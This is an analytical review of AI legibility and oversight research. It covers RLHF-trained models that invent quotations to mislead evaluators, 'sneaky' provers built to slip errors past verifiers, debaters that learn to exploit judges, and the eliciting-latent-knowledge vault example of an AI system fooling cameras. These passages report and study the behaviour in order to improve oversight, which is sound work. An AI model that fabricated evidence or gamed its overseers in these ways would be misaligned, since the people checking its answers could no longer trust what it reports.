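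Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had convinced them. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. When asked what would happen if funders redirected money to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures. An evaluator accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

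After RLHF, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them than for the programs from before RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

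For comparison, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for approval. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators much less often. Because the training rewarded only the answer, their explanations on the passage questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". The increase in misleading outputs therefore seems to come from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

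Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, make a serious criticism of the reward used in training. They examined the code for the passage questions and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model in training was given just the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o, in a check the critics ran, judged too little to settle the question in about 87% of cases. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

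Chandna and colleagues then reran the setup based on chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

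The original researchers say that they built this limitation in on purpose, and that real evaluators also often lack the time or information to check an answer. This is a fair description of some human feedback, but the paper presents its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention that the reward models never saw the passage. The paper is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

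The human results are still informative because evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that was right only about half the time. The model's advantage over them was skill at arguing rather than greater knowledge. The rerun doesn't test this advantage because no people judged its outputs. At 72% accuracy, a model still gets 28% of answers wrong, and it can defend those more persuasively than a less accurate model would.

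The programming result has held up better. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged denser code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### Solutions that a small model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it whenever its final answer was correct. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According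 to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those the model wrote before this training.

To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions and the verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct. Ideally, the pair would have two properties:

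- Completeness: the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every solution.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

Completeness includes accepting right answers, and soundness means catching every error an opponent presents. No real model achieves either, so the goal was a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

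Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers train a fresh verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover against that verifier. Its instructions tell it either to be helpful and solve the problem correctly, or to be deceptive (the paper says "sneaky") and slip in a subtle mistake that changes the answer. Let *s* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is then:

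- *s* if *s* is positive and the solution fits the role (right for the helpful role, wrong for the deceptive one)
- −*s* if *s* is positive but the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if *s* is zero or negative

The prover therefore has to be convincing in both roles. Each new verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the last one, so the deceptive prover has to find new ones. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the deceptive solution correctly put Shawna's age at 9 but calculated 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, all the arithmetic was correct, so a reader could find the mistake only by going back to the question. The solution had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

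In the main human test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments, again with 45 seconds per solution. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so they couldn't score well by accepting everything. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these as accurately as solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written maths. The prover also solved far more problems than that model.

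However, it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that performance improved half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, a term they credit to a 2022 essay by Jan Leike.

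The experiment measures both the performance lost and people's ability to judge the result, but it has gaps. The main test used mistakes that the helpful prover made by accident. The finding that people also struggled increasingly with deliberately deceptive solutions comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part. They had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain their drop in accuracy. The abstract reports the finding without this warning.

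The method also works only if the gap between the models is moderate. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions ended up accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, but they didn't tune the settings for each size, so the exact limits may mean little.

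Training also requires problems with known answers, because the verifier must be told which solutions are wrong. In a variant, the researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier and used the known answers only to retrain the verifier between rounds. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately. That result also comes from the flawed pilot.

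### Translating a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues point out that their method may exaggerate the tax, because the prover must use the same text both to solve the problem and to explain the solution. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee built such a system. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then reads the finished solution and rewrites it for a small verifier. The translator also has a deceptive role, in which it writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, so the verifier gets the same kind of practice as before. The researchers used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues and tested them on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

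| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original prover-verifier method | 22.3% |

By this measure, the legibility tax falls from about 35 points to 0.1, or one problem in the test. The 35-point figure is probably too high. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original method had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may be a main reason it did so badly. Kirchner and colleagues found a loss of about 20 points with stronger models.

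The 0.1 follows almost automatically from the design. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, and 99.8% of the translations did. This requirement is much weaker than requiring a translation to report the factors that produced the answer. A translator that kept the solver's answer but invented a completely different derivation would count as faithful. So would one that copied an unintelligible solution word for word, and that translator would score 57.0% without making the solution easier to check.

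The solver also gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator rewrites those solutions too. A good translation would make the mistake easier to see, while a bad one would turn a muddled solution that might have made a reader suspicious into a tidy argument for the same wrong answer. Accuracy would stay at 56.9% in either case.

The reward only partly favours the good translation. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses a flat 2 points if the verifier finds its translation no more convincing than the average of its other attempts. An above-average translation loses more the more convincing it is, but always less than 2 points, because the researchers standardize the scores within groups of four. The translator therefore does best with a wrong answer by being a little more convincing than average.

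Kim and Lee acknowledge that no people judged the translations. As evidence of legibility, they report that the outputs generally became shorter and more structured. Those qualities make prose feel clear, but readers in earlier experiments found explanations of right and wrong answers equally convincing. Of all these experiments, this one shows most clearly how a method's drawback can look negligible when nobody has measured its benefit.

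The translator may still work, since people can check an answer without knowing how the solver found it. Kim and Lee also improve on the earlier definition by separating checkability from correctness, since a model can get some problems wrong and still write solutions whose errors can be detected. If people could judge the translations as well as they judged the helpful prover's solutions, the tax would mainly be the computing power needed to run a second model.

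### What an opponent adds

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in which two language models argued for different answers to a question about a text that only they could read, and a weaker model or a person then picked an answer. Debate helped the weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Results from training for approval suggest instead that a more persuasive model makes its judges less accurate.

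An opponent can have this effect because when both sides of a debate get better at rhetoric, their gains largely cancel out. A single advocate who gets better at rhetoric wins more acceptance for right and wrong answers alike. In a debate, the remaining advantage comes from points that only one side can use, such as a relevant quotation or a mistake in the other side's argument. If the truth is easier to support than a falsehood, the side defending it gains more from skill at finding such points.

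Debate won't always expose a wrong answer, because a debater may defend it with an argument so tangled that the opponent can't show the judge where it fails. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Khan's experiments also guarded against invented quotations with a tool that checked whether quotations came from the text. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on judgments from that project, but without the tool or the text, and their language model learned to invent quotations.

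Other experiments suggest that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat a single advocate (a "consultant") when only the debaters had the source text. According to Carro and colleagues, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, as a search engine would.

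Carro and colleagues tested people without hiding any text from them. The experiment covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about one subject, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants had a single consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

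| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% (p = 0.028) |
| Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% (p = 1.0) |

The consultant's result is what we would expect if the arguments persuaded people without informing them. When the consultant is wrong about half the time, people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones end up near 50% accuracy.

The debate result is encouraging but uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultant group, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was 9 points higher than the consultant group's, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debaters hadn't discussed,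 but accuracy on those questions rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0.

Weaker models were less reliable judges than people. When the models were not instructed to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had fewer wrong answers than people for the debates to correct, and more right answers that a good argument for the wrong side could overturn.

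Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when debate works. Their judges were also language models, but they saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. In the debates, a critic (another copy of the stronger model) also said whether it agreed and why. Unlike most debaters, the critic could choose its side. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones:

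| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (stronger model, judge) | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

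In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. The critic therefore helped judges detect errors, whereas arguments for both sides written by a single model mostly made them more doubtful of any answer, right or wrong. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

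The researchers hypothesize that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill from solving the problems, and if the judge keeps checking the answers itself. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also did less checking once they had a critique to read, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarize. Because both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, the results can't show which matters more.

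Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On these tasks, having an independent critic therefore seems to matter more than the exchange that follows. This may not hold when the judge can't run a test or compare a grid and has to follow the argument.

True answers may have a further advantage if models argue better for what they believe, though only when those beliefs are correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they defend their own beliefs, but also that defending the opposite view can lead them to write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments.

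Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge decide. Debate could also serve as a training signal, but the debaters could then learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe two tests of this from 2026. Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained with debate exploited the reward less than models trained with standard AI feedback. An opponent may therefore reduce the problem that Wen and colleagues studied without removing it.

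According to Elasky and colleagues, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight in 2025 and found that debate worked best when a weaker model oversaw a stronger one. But the success rate of all four fell as the capability gap between the models grew.

### Whether weaker models can follow the trace

A weaker judge might also read the stronger model's reasoning trace directly. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how useful such traces are to weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models, which had worked on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the LSAT. They then gave two small models the problem and the first part of a trace, and had them finish the solution. By repeating this with longer and longer portions, they could calculate

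transfer utility = the small models' average accuracy across all the portions

A trace scores highly if it helps a weaker model from early on, and poorly if it skips steps that only a stronger model can fill in.

Roytburg and colleagues' study shows that a very accurate model can be hard to follow, but it doesn't establish that more accurate models generally are. Its abstract says that the traces of the most accurate models were the least useful. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate of the twelve models (81%) and came eleventh for transfer utility. But Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, among the next most accurate at 70%, came first and third, and Magistral Small, only seventh in accuracy, came last. The study reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the published rankings give only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few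 models.

Transfer utility also covers only half of legibility, because the researchers calculated it from problems that the stronger models had solved correctly. It measures how much a correct trace helps but not whether a wrong one misleads. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which small models judged whether complete traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural mistakes. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end.

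On the maths problems, the small models were better at judging traces from models with high transfer utility, catching more of the wrong traces and raising fewer false alarms. With GPT-OSS-120B, which had lower transfer utility, they spotted inserted mistakes fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1, but scored only 0.47 on natural mistakes. For Kimi K2, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. An experiment that used only inserted mistakes would have made GPT-OSS-120B look much easier to oversee than it was.

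On the LSAT puzzles, where the researchers used inserted mistakes, the small models raised fewer false alarms with traces that had high transfer utility, but caught no more of the wrong traces. On the science questions, the advantage of high-utility traces disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length. A small model that can redo a line of algebra still can't work out a chemistry fact it never learned, however clearly the trace states it.

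Ordinary training doesn't seem to push models towards useful traces. On problems that every model had solved, scores from the three reward models examined were almost unrelated to transfer utility. The correlations don't prove that raising transfer utility would make mistakes easier to catch, and the study had no human participants. The most useful traces might also be impractical for people, since those of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged roughly 4,000 tokens or more, far more than Kirchner's contractors could have read in 45 seconds.

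## Does legibility only look cheap when AI is very capable?

Kim and Lee's translator made legibility look almost free, but they didn't test whether people could check its outputs. Legibility may look cheap in the same way whenever a very capable model writes fluently and nobody tests its readers. The argument goes like this:

1. People judge how legible an output is partly by how clear it feels.
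2. A capable model can make its output feel clear at little cost.
3. An output can feel clearer without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.
4. So the measured legibility tax can fall while the true tax stays the same.

The measured legibility tax is what a developer gives up to make outputs seem legible, not the true tax of making outputs that people can check.

Good evidence suggests that ordinary users judge legibility by how clear an output feels. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues thought explanations justified wrong answers as well as right ones, and the doctors who read chest X-rays liked text explanations best even though these misled them most. Nobody seems to have studied how developers judge legibility, and they may rely less on impressions.

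Capable models can easily write clear prose. ChatGPT could already defend wrong answers fluently in the older experiments. But not everything capable models produce is easy to understand. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was millions of lines of computer code with no accompanying paper. According to Landymore in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said "I can't produce anything readable anyway" and guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary.

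Explanations can also seem clearer without helping people judge answers better. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at spotting wrong ones, and training models for human approval made their wrong answers more convincing. In other experiments, though, explanations did help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The argument supports only the conclusion that the measured legibility tax *can* mislead. The stronger claim that the gap between the measured and true tax grows as models become more capable is an extrapolation. Testing it would require measuring, across several generations of models, how clear people find the outputs and how well they can judge them. The argument is also not a reason to think that the true tax is high.

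### A thousand answers

Accuracy can hide the problem as well as surveys can. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 answers from an older model and 1,000 from a newer one:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 980 |
| Right answers accepted | 560 (80%) | 951 (97%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 150 of 300 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Correct judgments | 71.0% | 95.3% |
| Correct judgments if reviewers accepted everything | 70.0% | 98.0% |
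| Error detection | 50% | 10% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 7 points |

The reviewers now miss nine out of ten of the newer model's mistakes, and they would judge more answers correctly if they accepted them all without reading. Yet their accuracy has risen by 24 points, which might mislead a developer into concluding that the newer model's answers are much easier to judge.

The users of the newer model are still better off. Only 18 wrong answers get past the reviewers instead of 150, and about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong instead of 21%. The reviewers also have good reason to be less strict. If they also accepted 80% of the newer model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, they would let through 8 fewer mistakes but reject 167 more right answers. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 21 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which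 isn't true for trivia questions but might be for drug doses or any task where somebody could have planted the mistakes.

Most of the fall in error detection comes from this leniency. Signal detection theory, a standard way to model such decisions, assumes that reviewers accept every answer that seems convincing enough. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, and the usual version gives both groups bell curves of equal width. On these assumptions, reviewers who could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as they did with the older model, but were lenient enough to accept 97% of the right ones, would accept about 85% of the wrong ones. Error detection would drop from 50% to 15% through leniency alone. Only the remaining 5 points of the fall would come from the newer model's mistakes being harder to recognise.

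Reviewers are unlikely to notice the decline on their own. Someone who judges 50 of the newer model's answers will encounter one mistake on average, so even being told which answers were wrong would teach them little.

### The diamond in the vault

A model could make its answers easy to accept by learning what people are likely to believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

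To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The researchers therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to use the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for simple situations that they fully understand, so the reporter has to learn from those. It could learn to do either of two things:

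- A *direct translator* converts the system's picture of the world into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

In the simple situations people draw the right conclusions, so the two reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favour the translator. When the video would fool a person, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the training answers included any human mistakes, the simulator would fit the data better than the translator, because it would repeat those mistakes. Something similar happened when Wen and colleagues trained models for approval, since the reward favoured whatever convinced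 the raters.

A human simulator's answers would seem clear because they would match what its users already believed. It would also pass any test that used only questions people can answer for themselves. A developer who relied on such tests would measure the same legibility tax for both reporters and couldn't tell which one training had produced.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, and they write that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. So the vault example shows that good answers to easy questions can't rule out misleading answers to hard ones, not that capable models will give them. The problem has also proved hard to fix. A human simulator's answers depend only on what people can observe, so one proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* would reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the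 system's internal state. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among situations that fit the video.

### Illusions in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, raise a similar worry about scientists. They review psychological studies in which people mistook access to knowledge for knowledge of their own. In one, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for saying so. In another, students who answered test questions with an AI's help overestimated what they knew. People also prefer explanations that are simple, broad and full of numbers, and many proposed AI tools for science are meant to supply these.

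Testing answers one at a time would not reveal some of these illusions. Scientists who use AI to generate and test hypotheses may come to believe that they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing, when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They could make this mistake even if they judged each of the tool's answers correctly.

Messeri and Crockett expect the risks to persist as models improve, and think they may grow as tools become more convincingly human. They also say more sophisticated models "cannot" overcome the illusions, because the illusions come from how people extend trust. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, since much of the evidence concerns trust in other people, search engines and earlier AI. Having the chatbot warn people when a chart couldn't answer their question was a fairly simple technical change, and it did make them better at recognising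 unsupported conclusions.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives some evidence that an explanation's coherence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Language models tuned software in two tasks and explained their choices. In the task where they could observe little of what determined the results, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations matched the measured effects. In the task where they could observe more, their explanations matched the effects 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. Chacón Sartori suggests that models that explain better may therefore be riskier, but this is a conjecture from two tasks, and the study involved no human readers.

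### Explanations too complex to follow

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in effect, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, that explanations of the most advanced systems will always lose some accuracy when they are made understandable. Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. A list of all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless as an explanation. Mentioning only the two most important facts would make the explanation easy to follow, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

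Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If decisions are like these strings, some have no complete explanation shorter than the model itself. A system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes miss the best one, and that loss would be a legibility tax.

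The compression result shows that some strings can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that useful decisions are among them. Yampolskiy also requires explanations to be completely accurate, which legibility does not. In Yampolskiy's own example of an ideal explanation, a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation contains nothing about the program's internal workings.

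### Better models may also explain better

A model that is better at making bad explanations convincing is presumably also better at writing good ones. Explanations became more faithful as models grew from very small to moderate size, but the trend beyond that is unclear. Capable models can also criticise each other's answers, and this helped weaker judges catch mistakes when the critic was good enough.

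Faithfulness alone wouldn't be enough, though. As a model improves, it stops making the mistakes that are easiest to find. Those that remain are likely to be subtle, and the model may not detect them. A faithful explanation of such a mistake would include the faulty step, but most readers would think the step was sound. For readers to get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, they have to get better at finding these steps, or the model has to indicate when its answer is uncertain.

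### What a proof checker does not give a reader

In mathematics, people can know that an argument is correct without following it, because a computer can check it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a gap in an earlier version that took a year to repair. Dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Wiles's proof in Lean, a programming language that requires every step to be written out, however trivial, and checks that each one follows logically. This took 11 days, 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

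Lean separates valid proofs from invalid ones almost perfectly, because an argument's persuasiveness has no effect on it. Translating a proof into Lean is still a legibility tax, but a much smaller one than it used to be. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens, which would have cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a £1 million grant to work on the same task for five years.

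However, the checker can't confirm that the theorem it has checked is the one readers have in mind. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any proof of it. The Anthropic team avoided this problem by using a program to confirm that their statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

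Other statements are much harder to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 290 of its theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume the main theorem had been checked, just as people misread bar charts that were accurate but didn't show what they assumed.

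The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that made a bogus proof a few lines long appear valid. Using several checkers reduces this risk. According to Williams in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), independent mathematicians ran several checkers on all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

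A checked proof doesn't have to teach its readers anything either. Buzzard judged that the Fermat code "adds nothing" to the mathematics, because it follows the published proof. The Riemann proof is new, and the organisations behind Lean and its library confirmed it within a day. But Buzzard said of it, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett in *After the heroes*, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something nobody can understand shouldn't count as a proof, since proofs are supposed to give people insight. The Riemann hypothesis is true however this disagreement about the word "proof" and the purpose of mathematics is settled.

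The unreadable proof poses little risk of illusory understanding, because mathematicians know they don't understand it. The risk would return if someone asked a model for a readable summary, because Lean has checked the code but can't check whether a few pages of English describe the code's main idea correctly. Anthropic itself doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations written for people. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants the profession to put less emphasis on being first to prove results and more on digesting them.

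Most of the tasks in the earlier experiments have no equivalent of Lean. Nobody can formally define "shows pneumonia" for an X-ray, or "original" for a competition entry, in a way that lets a computer check the answer.

### Two weeks with a lattice attack

Experts can sometimes understand what an AI system has discovered. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic showed several cryptographers a collection of results about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods rely on hard problems about lattices to resist future quantum computers. Two weeks later, the cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG stands for Cryptography Incident Review Group.)

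The main result was a faster way for a quantum computer to attack lattices made of similar structured components. Two numbers matter here, the size of each component (the degree *n*) and the number of components (the rank *k*). Leaving out less important factors, the attack takes about this many steps:

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in *k*. If the rank stays fixed, this grows far more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. But the American encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by raising *k*, which makes the attack much slower. The group estimated that even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. It recommended that people continue to adopt the standards, but at the highest security level they can manage, because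 it expected the attack to improve.

People who had only heard about the result could easily misjudge it. Shortly before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026), an expert on quantum computing, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the lattice problems behind the standards could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and that the attack seemed to be impractical because of large constants. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, records that after the paper came out, Aaronson added that the most important new information was how badly the attack scales with the rank. The day after the release, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gave a similar explanation of why the standards were safe for now, though he expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the result meant for them.

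This is encouraging, because the experts worked out consequences that the paper's title and early descriptions didn't reveal. But nobody gave them a subtly flawed version of the attack to see whether they would reject it, so this didn't test whether they could detect errors. They also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, so part of their assessment depended on AI too. And they were leading specialists who spent two weeks on one set of results. Assessing the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would take many such groups. Three papers in that release have already been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

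Anthropic also reported that it had found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers. Cryptographers can check an attack step by step, but a failed search gives them no attack to check. The group therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they put in.

### Checking may stay easier than solving

Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. Anyone could follow the highlighted routes through the large mazes, and a computer can check the Riemann proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over a century and a half. If this holds for most of what AI systems produce, people may be able to oversee systems far more capable than themselves.

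But checking can be easier than solving and still be too hard for a person. To confirm that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves, a player has to consider every possible reply. If the opponent has three replies at each of the 11 turns before the end, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines to check. A computer could check them in a moment, but a person would need an idea that covers many lines at once, such as "the king can never leave this corner". The extra work of finding and explaining such an idea is part of the true tax.

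Some answers come with nothing to check. Christiano and colleagues discuss adding more cameras to the vault that watch each other. They think this is worth doing but aren't satisfied, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all the cameras. They also think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

The argument that legibility only looks easy is strongest when readers have only the system's own account, and weakest when an answer comes with something that people or simple programs can verify. How many important tasks belong in each group is an open question, and the answer may change as formal methods spread.

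### How to measure real legibility

Developers could plant errors among a model's answers and count how many their reviewers catch, since ordinary use produces too few errors to measure this well. If reviewers caught 2 of the newer model's 20 mistakes in the 1,000-answer example, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 1% to 32%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, it would be roughly 6% to 14%. The planted errors should resemble the model's own, because artificial ones can be much easier to spot. Developers could use real mistakes on problems that are hard for the reviewers but have known answers. The added errors may also make reviewers more suspicious than usual, so developers should compare kinds of explanation at the same error rate.

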